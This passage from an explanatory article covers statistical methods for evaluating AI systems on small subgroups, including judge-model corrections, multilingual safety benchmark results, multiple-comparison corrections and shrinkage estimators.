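The 40 human labels on their own would have given 80% plus or minus 12.4 points. The judge's 1,000 grades therefore improved the result about as much as ten more human labels would have. Arawjo gives the general formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones:

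effective number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the example, ρ² is 0.21, even though the judge and humans agree on 85% of the answers. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels. Arawjo also advises not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

The formula also shows why small groups gain less from a judge. If a group has 60 answers in total and people have labelled 40, even a good judge with a ρ² of 0.6 raises the effective number only to 50, whereas having people label the other 20 would raise it to 60.

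A bad judge can make matters worse. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, and used older models' results as the predictions. With a poor predictor, the plain correction had a typical error of 10.6 points, compared with 8.2 for the sampled questions alone. A tuned version, which gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative, brought this down to 8.0. (Kawano and colleagues reduce the error further by smoothing the corrected scores across groups.)

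If the judge and the humans agree on all 40 answers, the estimated correction is zero, with no uncertainty, and the interval returns to plus or minus 1.4 points. That is too narrow, because a judge that is wrong up to 9% of the time could still agree with the humans on all 40. The previous section described the same problem for a system with a perfect score. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels, one for a mistake in each direction, which would widen the margin in the example to about 7 points.

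### Labels from another group

The human labels have to come from the subgroup itself. Checking the judge only in English and applying the same correction to every language can fail, even if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in all of them.

The judge in this example again has s = 0.9 and c = 0.7. In English, the true rate is 90% and the judge reports 84%, so the correction is +6 points. In the smaller language, the true rate is 50% and the judge reports 60%. Applying the English correction raises this to 66%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

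Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer a different formula, which solves the equation for the judge's expected score:

corrected score = (judge score + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With 60% this gives 0.3/0.6, or 50%, which is right. The formula also works with labels from data that have a different true rate, but only if s and c are the same there. The agreement rates in TukaBench make it doubtful that s and c are the same across languages. With labels from the subgroup itself, neither formula needs estimates from English data.

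The labelled answers also have to be a random sample of the subgroup's answers. The tester shouldn't use them to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then do better on those answers than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum.

Human labeling can be cheap. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 for each evaluation of a response. At that rate, having three people label 40 answers would cost $24 per language, plus the effort of finding the labelers. It is hard to see a good reason not to do this for the languages in TukaBench.

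### When more labels make the interval worse

Random sampling matters because a biased sample stays biased as it grows. Kawano and colleagues show this with PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models and rated every response from 1 to 100. At each step, participants saw several responses and chose one to continue with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7, and the rejected ones 54.1.

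Because PRISM contains all the ratings, the true averages are known. Kawano and colleagues drew 100 samples at each sample size, with a rejected response nearly twice as likely to appear as a chosen one. They then estimated satisfaction in 63 categories as if the samples were random. The bias stayed as the samples grew, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95%.

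The sampling rates imply that about 39% of all responses were chosen ones, which makes the estimated average almost 4 points too low. With random samples, the typical error per category was 2.5 points when a tenth of the responses were labeled and 1.7 points when a fifth were. By a rough calculation, with a bias of almost 4 points, this doubling of the labeled data would lower the chance that the interval contains the true value from about 70% to about 40%.

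In the study, prediction-powered inference removes less than a fifth of this bias because the judge model's scores barely reflect what is unusual about the sample. The judge scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while the participants' ratings differed by about 28 points.

Weighting would correct this bias if the tester knew the sampling rates, because each chosen response could then count almost twice. But responses often reach human graders because someone complained or a filter flagged them, and nobody knows the rates. Kawano and colleagues, citing Pfohl and colleagues (2025), write that estimates for a category can then be biased unless the tester models the selection explicitly. The tester can't tell from the labels alone whether that model is right.

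Selection can also happen unintentionally. The items available for a small group are often the ones that a few volunteers thought of or that were easiest to translate.

### Translated prompts and local ones

TukaBench includes two versions of the same 100 harmful requests from an English benchmark. One is a faithful translation that keeps the Western setting. For the other, native speakers first adapted the requests to African settings, with local names and institutions, and then had them translated. The adapted requests also exist in English. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, according to GPT-4.1 as the judge, with an average over the seven African languages:

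| Model | Original, English | Original, African languages | Adapted, English | Adapted, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

In Swahili, GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to the 100 translated requests and 11 to the adapted ones. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 3.7% and 6% to 19%, which do not overlap. The first interval is reasonable for requests like the translated ones but much too low for what Swahili speakers might ask.

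Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk in real use. That seems right, but the table suggests that language is not the only cause. Adaptation also raised the rate in English, by 20 points for GPT-4o, compared with 13 in the African languages. A model may have learned to refuse familiar requests about familiar places and do worse when the setting changes, whatever the language.

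The adapted requests may also be less clearly harmful. In the paper's examples, the original asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, while the adapted one asks which tactics schools use to cheat in Ugandan exams, which a journalist might also ask.

### Misunderstanding is not refusal

Most safety tests sort answers into harmful and not harmful, or into refusals and everything else. TukaBench adds a third label, "deflected", for answers that neither help nor refuse, typically because the model didn't understand the request.

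Across all models and the main sets of prompts, the share of harmful answers was almost the same in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%). But refusals were less common in the African languages (62.7%, against 78.1% in English), and deflections were more common (20.1%, against 6.1%). GPT-3.5 is the extreme case. It refused 56% of the requests in English and only 18% of those in the African languages, and confused answers made up most of the difference. Its rates of harmful answers were 40% in English and 38% in the African languages, so those rates alone would make it look equally safe in both.

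These confused answers count as failures in a test that records only refusals, like LSR, and as successes in a test that records only harmful answers. Neither is right, since a confused answer doesn't show what the model would do if it understood.

On one set of Amharic prompts, deflections fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with the later Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension can turn deflected answers into harmful ones. If so, a model that looks safe in a small language may become less safe as its comprehension improves, unless its safety training in that language improves too.

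### Thousands of ratings from a handful of people

When people grade the answers, the graders are a sample too. The 40 labels in the earlier example might all come from two native speakers. The corrected margin of 11 points accounts for the choice of the 40 answers, but not the choice of those two speakers.

This matters most where reasonable people disagree, as they do about whether a remark is offensive. DICES-350 is a dataset of 350 conversations for studying such disagreements about safety. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that each conversation has over 100 human judgments, from people with varied demographic backgrounds.

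A group's ratings can come from far fewer people than the number of ratings suggests. If the same 100 people rated all 350 conversations and ten of them belonged to some group, that group would have 3,500 ratings. Treating those ratings as independent would give a score of 70% a margin of error of 1.5 points. But some people rate more strictly than others. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, having only ten raters gives a margin of about 11 points, however many conversations they rate.

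Intersectional subgroups quickly become small. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, so a pool of 100 raters has about four people in each. The average of four people's opinions is useful, but it isn't the view of a whole group such as Asian women over 50.

One proposed shortcut is to ask a language model how a group would judge something. Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, using the average judgment of at least 50 members of each group as the truth. A single model's estimate of how women would rate the comments was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

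That is a good result for large groups and small budgets. It helps less here, because Amin and colleagues expect the models to do worse for rare or very specific groups, which appear less often in their training text. They still consider people indispensable for those groups. Nobody can check the estimates for such a group without enough of its members to provide a reference.

### Equal scores, unequal treatment

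Even with perfect grades and a fair sample, equal scores don't have to mean that a system treats two groups equally. The groups may differ in what they ask. In this made-up example, a medical chatbot scores 85% in both languages:

| Language | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Share of easy questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 75% | 50% | 85% |
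| Swahili | 90% | 65% | 80% | 85% |

The chatbot is worse in Swahili on both kinds of question, and its Swahili score matches its English score only because the Swahili questions are easier. Conversely, if the chatbot were equally good in both languages but only 20% of the Swahili questions were easy, it would score 79% in Swahili and appear to discriminate.

The right comparison depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether the chatbot answers the same question equally well in both languages, the tester should compare easy and hard questions separately, or weight both languages to the same mix. To find out how often it fails people in practice, the tester should keep each group's real mix. If Swahili speakers ask harder questions because they have fewer doctors to turn to, a score of 79% reflects a real disadvantage, even though the chatbot works equally well in both languages.

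Separating the questions by difficulty also makes each score less reliable, because it is based on fewer questions. If a test has 20 Swahili questions and 16 are easy, only four are hard. A chatbot that is right on 65% of hard questions would get all four right 18% of the time.

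## What goes wrong when many subgroups are compared at once?

When an evaluator compares many subgroups, some will look much better or worse than the rest by chance, usually those with the fewest items. The measured gap between the best and worst subgroups is therefore larger, on average, than the true gap. Statistical corrections limit false alarms, but they also make it harder to notice when a system really fails a small group.

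The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes combine. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations of six attributes, including ethnic background (nine categories) and nationality (twelve). Even if a system served all 2,592 groups equally well, separate tests at the 5% level would show a statistically significant gap for about 130 of them by chance.

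### The same groups at the top and the bottom

The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West. The counties with the highest rates are also mostly rural and lie in the same regions, often next door. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) explains both facts by the counties' small populations. A county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates if nobody dies of kidney cancer and one of the highest if one person does.

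Schools show the same pattern. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, the 50 smallest had six of the 50 best fifth-grade results and nine of the 50 worst. Chance would put one or two of them in each list. Average scores barely varied with school size. Donors had noticed only the small schools at the top, and Wainer thinks this mistake helped persuade them to spend over a billion dollars on making schools smaller.

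The same thing happens when a benchmark ranks languages by a system's accuracy. If the system is equally accurate in every language, most of the top and bottom places will go to the languages with the fewest items.

Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on 18 standard fairness datasets and looked for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy in each. That subgroup had ten or fewer members in four datasets, and only two members in two of those four. When they instead ranked subgroups by the upper end of the confidence interval, the lowest-ranked subgroup always had at least 27 members. When they used the lower end, it had 12 or fewer members in six datasets, including one where it was a single person.

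### Twenty groups with the same true score

Suppose a benchmark has 20 groups with 25 items each, and the system's true accuracy is 90% for all of them. A group scores 76% or less if the system gets at least six items wrong, which happens 3.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups scores that low is

1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁰ ≈ 49%

In about half of all repetitions, the worst group would score 76% or less. The best group would have a perfect score 77% of the time. The gap between best and worst would average 21 points even though the true gap is zero, so a gap this size is no evidence of unequal performance. Chance alone produces a gap of 32 points or more only about 4% of the time, so a gap that large would be worth taking seriously.

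Significance tests don't solve the problem if the evaluator runs one for each group. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the time. (With 25 items an exact test can't hit 5% precisely. It flags six wrong answers or more, which brings the figure back to 49%.)

When comparisons share data, the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower than this formula predicts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of four models, which make six pairs. The chance would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but it was about 19% in the paper's simulation.

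### Correcting the overstated gap

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found that six common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap between best and worst, overstate the differences on average. This can also mislead people about which attribute matters. If an evaluator divides the same data by age into 15 bands and by language into 40 groups, the languages will seem to differ more, even if the true differences are equally large.

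For one of the six, the variance between groups, the overstatement has a simple formula. With K groups, where group k's score has standard error σₖ,

expected variance of the scores = true variance + average of the σₖ²

The correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and to report zero if the result is negative. Suppose the scores of the 20 groups have a standard deviation of 8 points, or a variance of 64. The standard errors are about 6 points, so the correction subtracts about 36. That leaves a variance of about 28, or a standard deviation of about 5.3 points.

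Putting an interval around this figure needs more care. The bootstrap resamples data that already contain sampling noise, and so adds a second layer of it. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each resample, which they call the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on 100 simulated groups with 50 people each:

| How often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance | All groups truly equal | Groups truly different |
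|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 15% |
| Single correction | 0% | 68% |
| Double correction | 99.7% | 95% |

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and measured what share of the high earners in each group it identified. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

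This tells the evaluator how much groups differ overall, but not which groups the system serves badly.

### What each correction guarantees

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, with the other 15 above 0.05. The number of groups flagged depends on the correction:

| Method | Which results it flags | Guarantee | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Every p-value below 0.05 | A 5% risk of a false alarm in each test | 5 |
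| Bonferroni | Every p-value below 0.05/20 | At most a 5% risk of any false alarm | 1 |
| Holm | The smallest if below 0.05/20, the next if below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails | The same as Bonferroni | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The k smallest, for the largest k where the k-th is at most k × 0.05/20 | On average, at most 5% of flags are false | 4 |

Bonferroni works because the chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. Himmelreich and colleagues recommend it only for independent groups, but the sum is an upper limit even when groups overlap. Overlap makes the method stricter than necessary. Holm gives the same protection and never flags fewer groups, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

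The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of flagging at least one subgroup falsely, and the *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls only the false discovery rate, and it requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

Simultaneous intervals apply the family-wise idea to error bars. If an evaluator reports 20 independent 95% intervals, the chance that all of them contain their true values is only 36%. Multiplying the standard error by 3.02 instead of 1.96 raises this to about 95% and makes each interval about 50% wider. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni. With 20 intervals, it allows each an error rate of 0.256% instead of 0.25%.

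All of these methods depend on counting every comparison. *evalci* corrects for all 36 pairs of nine models, even though it discusses only the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking, because unreported comparisons can still produce false alarms. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, corrects for the many words tested within each comparison but not across its nine domains. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive, which seems a fair way to handle comparisons too numerous to correct for.

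The choice of correction method often makes no difference. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested, language by language, whether AI models' answers are more alike than people's, and reported results under both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg. In its comparison of different models, both methods gave significant results for 13 languages. The choice matters when gaps are modest and items are few, as they often are for small groups.

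### What strictness costs

The next table again uses groups of 25 items each. The system's true accuracy is 90% for every group except one, and an exact test compares each group's score with 90%.

| Correction | Wrong answers needed for a flag | Risk of any false alarm if all groups are equal | Chance of catching a group at 80% | Chance of catching a group at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 20 groups | 6 | 49% | 38% | 81% |
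| Bonferroni, 20 groups | 8 | 4% | 11% | 49% |
| Bonferroni, 200 groups | 10 | 2% | 2% | 19% |

A strict correction nearly eliminates false alarms, but the evaluator then misses a real ten-point gap about nine times out of ten. In the last row, the evaluator is even less likely to notice the badly served group. That group's items and answers are the same as before, and its chance of being noticed falls only because the evaluator also tested 180 other groups. A developer could therefore hide a problem in one subgroup by adding subgroups without problems to the comparison.

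More items can make up for the correction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.1. By the same formula, correcting for 20 multiplies it by about 1.9. Such increases are feasible for a language with thousands of items, but rarely for one with 25.

Another proposal for handling noisy estimates for small groups is to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population and object only if the product is large. Himmelreich and colleagues show that if the limit is 0.01, a system can fail every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still count as fair.

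### Certificates and flags

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, set different error standards for *certifying* that a system works well enough for a group and *flagging* that it works badly for one. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they limit the risk of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the share that are false.

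Certificates use bounds that hold for all groups at once. The method resamples the test data many times and records the largest difference, over all groups, between the resampled score and the original one. The margin is a high percentile of these differences. Because overlapping groups share data in every resample, the method accounts for their overlap and is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction.

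Without an adjustment, the scores of tiny groups vary so much that they would determine the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore scale the differences by group size and treat groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, differently. This gives usable bounds for many more groups but looser bounds for the largest ones.

The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In one simulation with 100 data points, bounds that should have held for all groups 90% of the time did so 84% of the time. With that little data, the method certified only 15% of the groups it should have, compared with 74% with 1,600 data points.

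Cherian and Candès applied the flagging method to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending. They looked for groups whose members were wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average, and set the method so that, on average, at most 10% of flags would be false. Earlier work had found such a disparity for Black defendants. The audit flagged younger Black defendants in particular, but also nearly every other subgroup under 25, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

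An evaluator who applies the lower-end rule to every group, and passes the system only if every group passes, doesn't need a correction to prevent a wrong pass. A system with a bad group can pass only if that group passes its own test, which already limits the risk. But a good system becomes more likely to fail as the number of groups grows. With 300 items per group, a pass mark of 90% and a true accuracy of 95% in every group, each group passes nearly 90% of the time, but 20 groups all pass together less than 10% of the time.

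### Finding combinations worth a look

Software can now search combinations of attributes automatically. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a toolbox that does this for medical imaging. The user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. The toolbox then ranks the remaining groups by p-value and by size of gap, adds the two ranks, and displays the top groups. It uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and corrects the p-values with Holm's method.

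To limit the number of tests, meval compares each group only with people who share none of its defining attributes. For example, it compares women under 25 with everyone who is neither a woman nor under 25. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 59 groups if we include those defined by only one or two attributes. Comparing every pair would take 1,711 tests instead of 59. But young women might differ from older men because of age alone or gender alone, so a significant result doesn't show that the combination matters.

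Because meval selects groups with large gaps, the gaps it shows will tend to be overstated, even when the p-values are properly corrected. The minimum group size also hides the noisiest groups, which Lum and colleagues warn can further marginalise people who are already underrepresented in the data.

Narrow subgroups can have too little data to reveal a difference between models, even when the full test set is large. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict which intensive care patients will die in hospital, across 158 subgroups chosen in advance. The test data covered about 50,000 admissions, far more than the number of items in most benchmarks. The share of subgroups with enough data to detect a meaningful difference between the models fell from 75% for single attributes to 31% for pairs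 and zero for combinations of three.

Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest vulnerability score, which combines the models' disagreement with the death rate, but there were only 581 of them, too few for a firm conclusion. Of the nine subgroups with a clear difference between the models, only heart patients as a whole (3,386 people) had enough data. No subgroup met the study's full standard for high priority, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

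Adu Bonsu also ran simulations, in which the 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and 95.5% with 100, reasonably close to the intended 95%. The test for differences did much worse. With 25 patients, its false positive rate was 60.6%. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix p-values that are this wrong.

The ranking of subgroups in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with a ranking in another part. This low correlation somewhat overstates how unstable the rankings are, because the second ranking used only the models' disagreement and left out the death rate. Adu Bonsu advises treating the rankings as candidates for validation.

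### Slices that users choose themselves

Some evaluators want to let users decide which subgroups matter. Jung, Lee and colleagues (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026) built an experimental leaderboard from 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, which users can combine and weight to get their own ranking.

The colored grid shows win rates for the slices, but users see the error ranges only when they hover over a cell. Users need those ranges for most cells, because the 400 topics average about 340 votes each, or 13 per model.

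In a trial with ten people, one participant saw that a model had a 100% win rate in a mathematics education category and dismissed the result because the sample was small. Another added related topics to include more votes. Both reactions were sensible, but all ten participants had experience developing or evaluating AI models, so the trial is weak evidence of how other users would react.

Jung and colleagues also searched for models that do unusually well on particular topics. The model minimax-m1 won 138 mathematics contests and lost 30, a result more than eight standard errors from its usual performance, which no correction for multiple comparisons would overturn. Its result in advanced number theory, at 4.16 standard errors, is less secure, because a Bonferroni correction for all 21,200 combinations of model and narrow topic would require 4.7.

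Error ranges can't protect users from being misled when they search through many slices for a result they like. If ten models are equally good, any given model has a 65% chance of leading in at least one of ten independent slices. Someone who already favours a model can therefore usually find a slice where it leads.

### Correct strictly, or follow up?

The case for strict correction is that false alarms do harm. Lum and colleagues point out that a developer who retrains a model to close a gap that doesn't exist may make the model worse for everyone. False alarms also take up the time of the few people who can write and check test items in a small language, and after several of them, developers may ignore later warnings.

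Under a strict test, a small group's poor result rarely counts as significant, so its problems stay hidden. An evaluator can instead use a poor result as a reason to test the group again on new items. For the 20 groups with 25 items each, that could mean retesting every group with at least four wrong answers. If one group's true accuracy is 80% and the others' is 90%, this rule flags the weaker group 77% of the time. It also flags an average of four or five groups that have no problem.

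The evaluator then writes 200 new items for each of the five or six remaining groups and applies a Bonferroni correction for only those groups. This takes about 1,000 new items and finds the bad group roughly 70% of the time, with at most a 5% risk of any false alarm. Spreading 1,000 items over all 20 groups and correcting for 20 tests would find it less than 40% of the time.

The second test has to leave out the original 25 items. The evaluator picked these groups because they had scored badly, so including the old answers would carry any bad luck over into the new result. New variants of the old templates would be little better. If the evaluator can't write new items, they can use half of the existing ones to find groups that seem to score badly and the other half to test those groups, as Cherian and Candès suggest for very large collections of groups, but half of 25 items is too few for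 a useful test.

Following up seems clearly better for finding problems, provided somebody writes the new items, because an unchecked lead doesn't help the group. Strict correction is the right standard for certificates, where a mistake means telling people that a system is safe for them when it isn't. If the evaluator already has reason to worry about one group, such as complaints from its members, they can name that group in advance and test it separately at the full 5% level.

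## Can results from other groups sharpen the estimate for a small one?

Using results from other groups can make a small group's estimate more accurate on average, but it makes the estimate less accurate for a group that really is unusual. In published tests, this method usually cut the typical error by between a tenth and a half. It moves each small group's score towards the value that the other results predict, so a system that works badly for one small group can get a good score for it.

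Suppose a group has only 20 items and nobody can write more. The tester can report a *direct estimate*, the group's score on its own items. This is right on average over repeated samples, but any single result may be far off. The tester can instead report a *pooled estimate*, the average over all groups, which hardly changes from sample to sample but is wrong by however much this group differs from that average.

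### A weighted average of the two

A compromise is to report wz + (1 − w)f, where z is the group's own score, f is the value predicted from other groups' results (in the simplest case, their average) and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Let V be the sampling variance of z, which is its standard error squared. Let A be the true variation between groups, or more exactly the average squared distance between a group's true rate and its predicted one. The luck of the draw in a group's items has nothing to do with how unusual the group is, so the two sources of error simply add up:

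expected squared error = w²V + (1 − w)²A

The error is smallest where the derivative, 2wV − 2(1 − w)A, is zero. This gives

weight on the group's own data: w = A / (A + V)

The estimate depends more on the group's own score, and less on the prediction, when groups differ a lot or the group has many items.

The tester doesn't know A but can estimate it from the squared differences between scores and predictions. These average A + V, so subtracting V from each and averaging over all groups gives an estimate of A. (Lum and colleagues' correction for the variance between groups uses the same subtraction.) Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes*, because it uses the data to estimate a number that a Bayesian would otherwise have to assume. Pulling a noisy estimate towards a predicted value is called *shrinkage*.

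In the earlier example of 20 groups with standard errors of 6 points, V was 36 and the true variance was about 28, so w is 0.44. A group that scored 76% when the average was 90% would be reported as 84%. The typical error is 6 points for the direct estimate, 5.3 for the pooled one and 4 for the compromise.

Aigner and Cain's employer uses the same formula to average a worker's test score with the mean of the worker's group. A small sample moves the estimate for a group towards the other groups, just as a noisy test moves the estimate for a worker towards the group mean.

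A national survey reaches few people in any one small town, so survey statisticians have long used such averages, a practice they call *small area estimation*. Kawano and colleagues apply these methods to AI testing, building on the Fay–Herriot model from a 1979 study of incomes in small places. James and Stein showed in 1961 that, with three or more groups, a suitable amount of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, at least when the errors are normally distributed with equal variance. This guarantee applies only to the total over all groups, so the estimates for some groups may not improve.

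### Borrowing from people who share an attribute

The prediction can be much better than a plain average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used records of American hospital admissions for diabetes. A sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and six were both Hispanic and over 80. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than ten patients. Six women are too few to judge a system by, but thousands of other patients share their gender, age band or ethnicity.

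Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) had already used the same hospital records in *Model-based metrics*, where they tested systems that give each patient a risk score. (A different Miller wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) Their method uses all the patients at once to fit a statistical model of how the scores depend on a patient's outcome, demographic attributes and health measurements. It then simulates many scores for each group and calculates the group's error rates from them.

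Miller and colleagues tested the method by drawing ten samples of 5,000 from 96,229 admissions and treating the results on the full data as the truth. The improvement over direct estimates was largest for the smallest groups. They also ran a separate test with simulated heart patients, where they could vary the true pattern. When the system's scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as race with age, a model that ignored combinations did worse than the direct estimates, even for some of the larger groups.

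Model-based metrics require a numerical risk score, so they don't apply to, say, a speech-recognition system that produces transcripts. Herlihy and colleagues also found the intervals too narrow. Their own method, structured regression, models the group's performance directly as a sum. There is a starting value, an effect for each race, age band and gender, a separate effect for each exact combination, and effects for clinical facts such as recent hospital stays. The method chooses the effects that minimise

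Σ (predicted performance − observed performance)² / V + λ × Σ |effect|

where the first sum runs over groups. The second term penalises large effects. With λ at zero, the combination effects reproduce the direct estimates exactly, and with a very large λ every group gets the same figure. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest, picks a λ in between.

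Across 20 samples of 5,000, structured regression was much more accurate than direct estimates for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower, and their average coverage across groups was still about right. But two simpler shrinkage methods, empirical Bayes and a James–Stein estimator, were nearly as accurate, so using shrinkage matters more than which method is used.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also adds up the effects of single attributes and combinations, but estimates from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be. It uses a formula by Stein, rather than cross-validation, to estimate a method's error without holding data back, which helps when data are scarce. SureMap was clearly more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes records and on census data. On speech recordings, it did about as well as a James–Stein estimator.

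Most of SureMap's gain came from the overall average and the effects of single attributes, which is a concern for intersectional subgroups. If a program correctly classifies 95% of all faces, 93% of women's and 92% of darker-skinned people's, subtracting both shortfalls from the overall rate predicts roughly 90% for darker-skinned women. If the combination causes additional errors, only data on darker-skinned women can show them.

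### Borrowing from other customers

Several organisations often buy the same AI model and test it on their own users. One hospital may have three patients from some group, while fifty hospitals together have 150. SureMap can combine their results, and each organisation has to share only the average score and number of people for each group, not individual records.

Khodak and colleagues simulated this with census data. They trained a model on data from California to predict who earns over $50,000, then evaluated it in 50 other states and territories, treating each as a separate customer. With a tenth of the data, SureMap halved the error in the estimate for a typical state. Achieving that without SureMap would take about four times as many people. SureMap increased the error for two of the 50. In a similar test on speech recordings, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for all 20 simulated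 customers.

These gains are more reassuring than gains from other groups' data because they come from data on the same group elsewhere. They still depend on the group being served about equally well everywhere. A developer or regulator would also have to collect the averages, and customers would have to be willing to reveal them.

The systems in these tests are old or simple. The hospital and census models were mostly logistic regressions, the speech recogniser was the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper, and the one large language model was Llama 3, from 2024. The arithmetic of shrinkage is the same for newer systems, but the size of the gain depends on how much a system's true performance varies between groups.

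### Tests on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied empirical Bayes to 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, divided by topic or task. They tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2b, Phi-3-Mini and OpenLLaMA-3B. A machine-learning model predicted accuracy on each topic from the topic's text, the language model's identity and its confidence in its answers. They drew 1,000 small samples from each benchmark and compared the estimates with results on the full benchmark.

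On average, the mean squared error was 30% lower than for direct estimates and 20% lower than for the predictions alone. Because this error is squared, a 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller, as 43% more items would. The intervals were 20% narrower.

When every group had exactly 20 items, this kind of shrinkage reduced the squared error by only 16% on the median benchmark. A direct estimate would improve by about the same amount with 24 items instead of 20. Shrinkage is worth using because it takes only computing time, but it doesn't replace writing more items.

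Leaving out the language model's identity and confidence hurt the predictions most, while leaving out the text of the topics made little difference. In effect, the method pulled each topic's estimate towards the language model's general level, which is least helpful for a small group that the system serves unusually badly.

Kawano and colleagues measure separately how much each kind of borrowing helps. Their test on 34 types of task, mentioned earlier, used phi-4, a Microsoft model from late 2024, and about 27 questions per type. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, starts with each group's tuned prediction-powered estimate, then shrinks it. The table adds one component at a time and shows the typical error in percentage points. Each column uses a different source of predictions: a small model specialised in mathematics, a small general model, or the share of about 2,200 earlier models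 that got each question right.

| Ingredients so far | Mathematics model | General model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| + shrinkage towards the plain average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| + predictions for individual questions | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| + a prediction for each task type | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| + closer borrowing within each benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

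Shrinkage towards a plain average barely helped, because the task types differ too much for the average to predict any of them well. The predictions for whole task types helped most. With the earlier models' results, the final error was 5.9 points, close to the 5.6 points for direct estimates from twice as many questions.

In the other test, Kawano and colleagues sampled satisfaction ratings from the PRISM dataset at random, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. The best version of smoothing lowered the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. Among the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, it narrowed the average interval from 15 points to 7. Smoothing worked this well partly because one of the predictors was whether the participant had chosen the response over its rivals, a strong sign of a high rating. Few testers have such a strong predictor for a small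 language.

### Borrowing how the judge errs

When a judge model grades most of the answers, a tester can also use other groups to learn how the judge's grades relate to human grades. This relationship may be similar across groups. For example, the judge might rarely use the top of the scale in any of them. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, learn this relationship from all the other groups, use it to adjust the judge's grades for the small group, and then correct the result with that group's own human labels.

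The earlier warning about applying an English correction to other languages doesn't apply here, because the final correction comes from the group itself. If the judge errs differently in Amharic, the borrowed adjustment fits badly and the interval gets wider, but the estimate doesn't move towards the other languages. (This assumes a random sample of labels, as before.)

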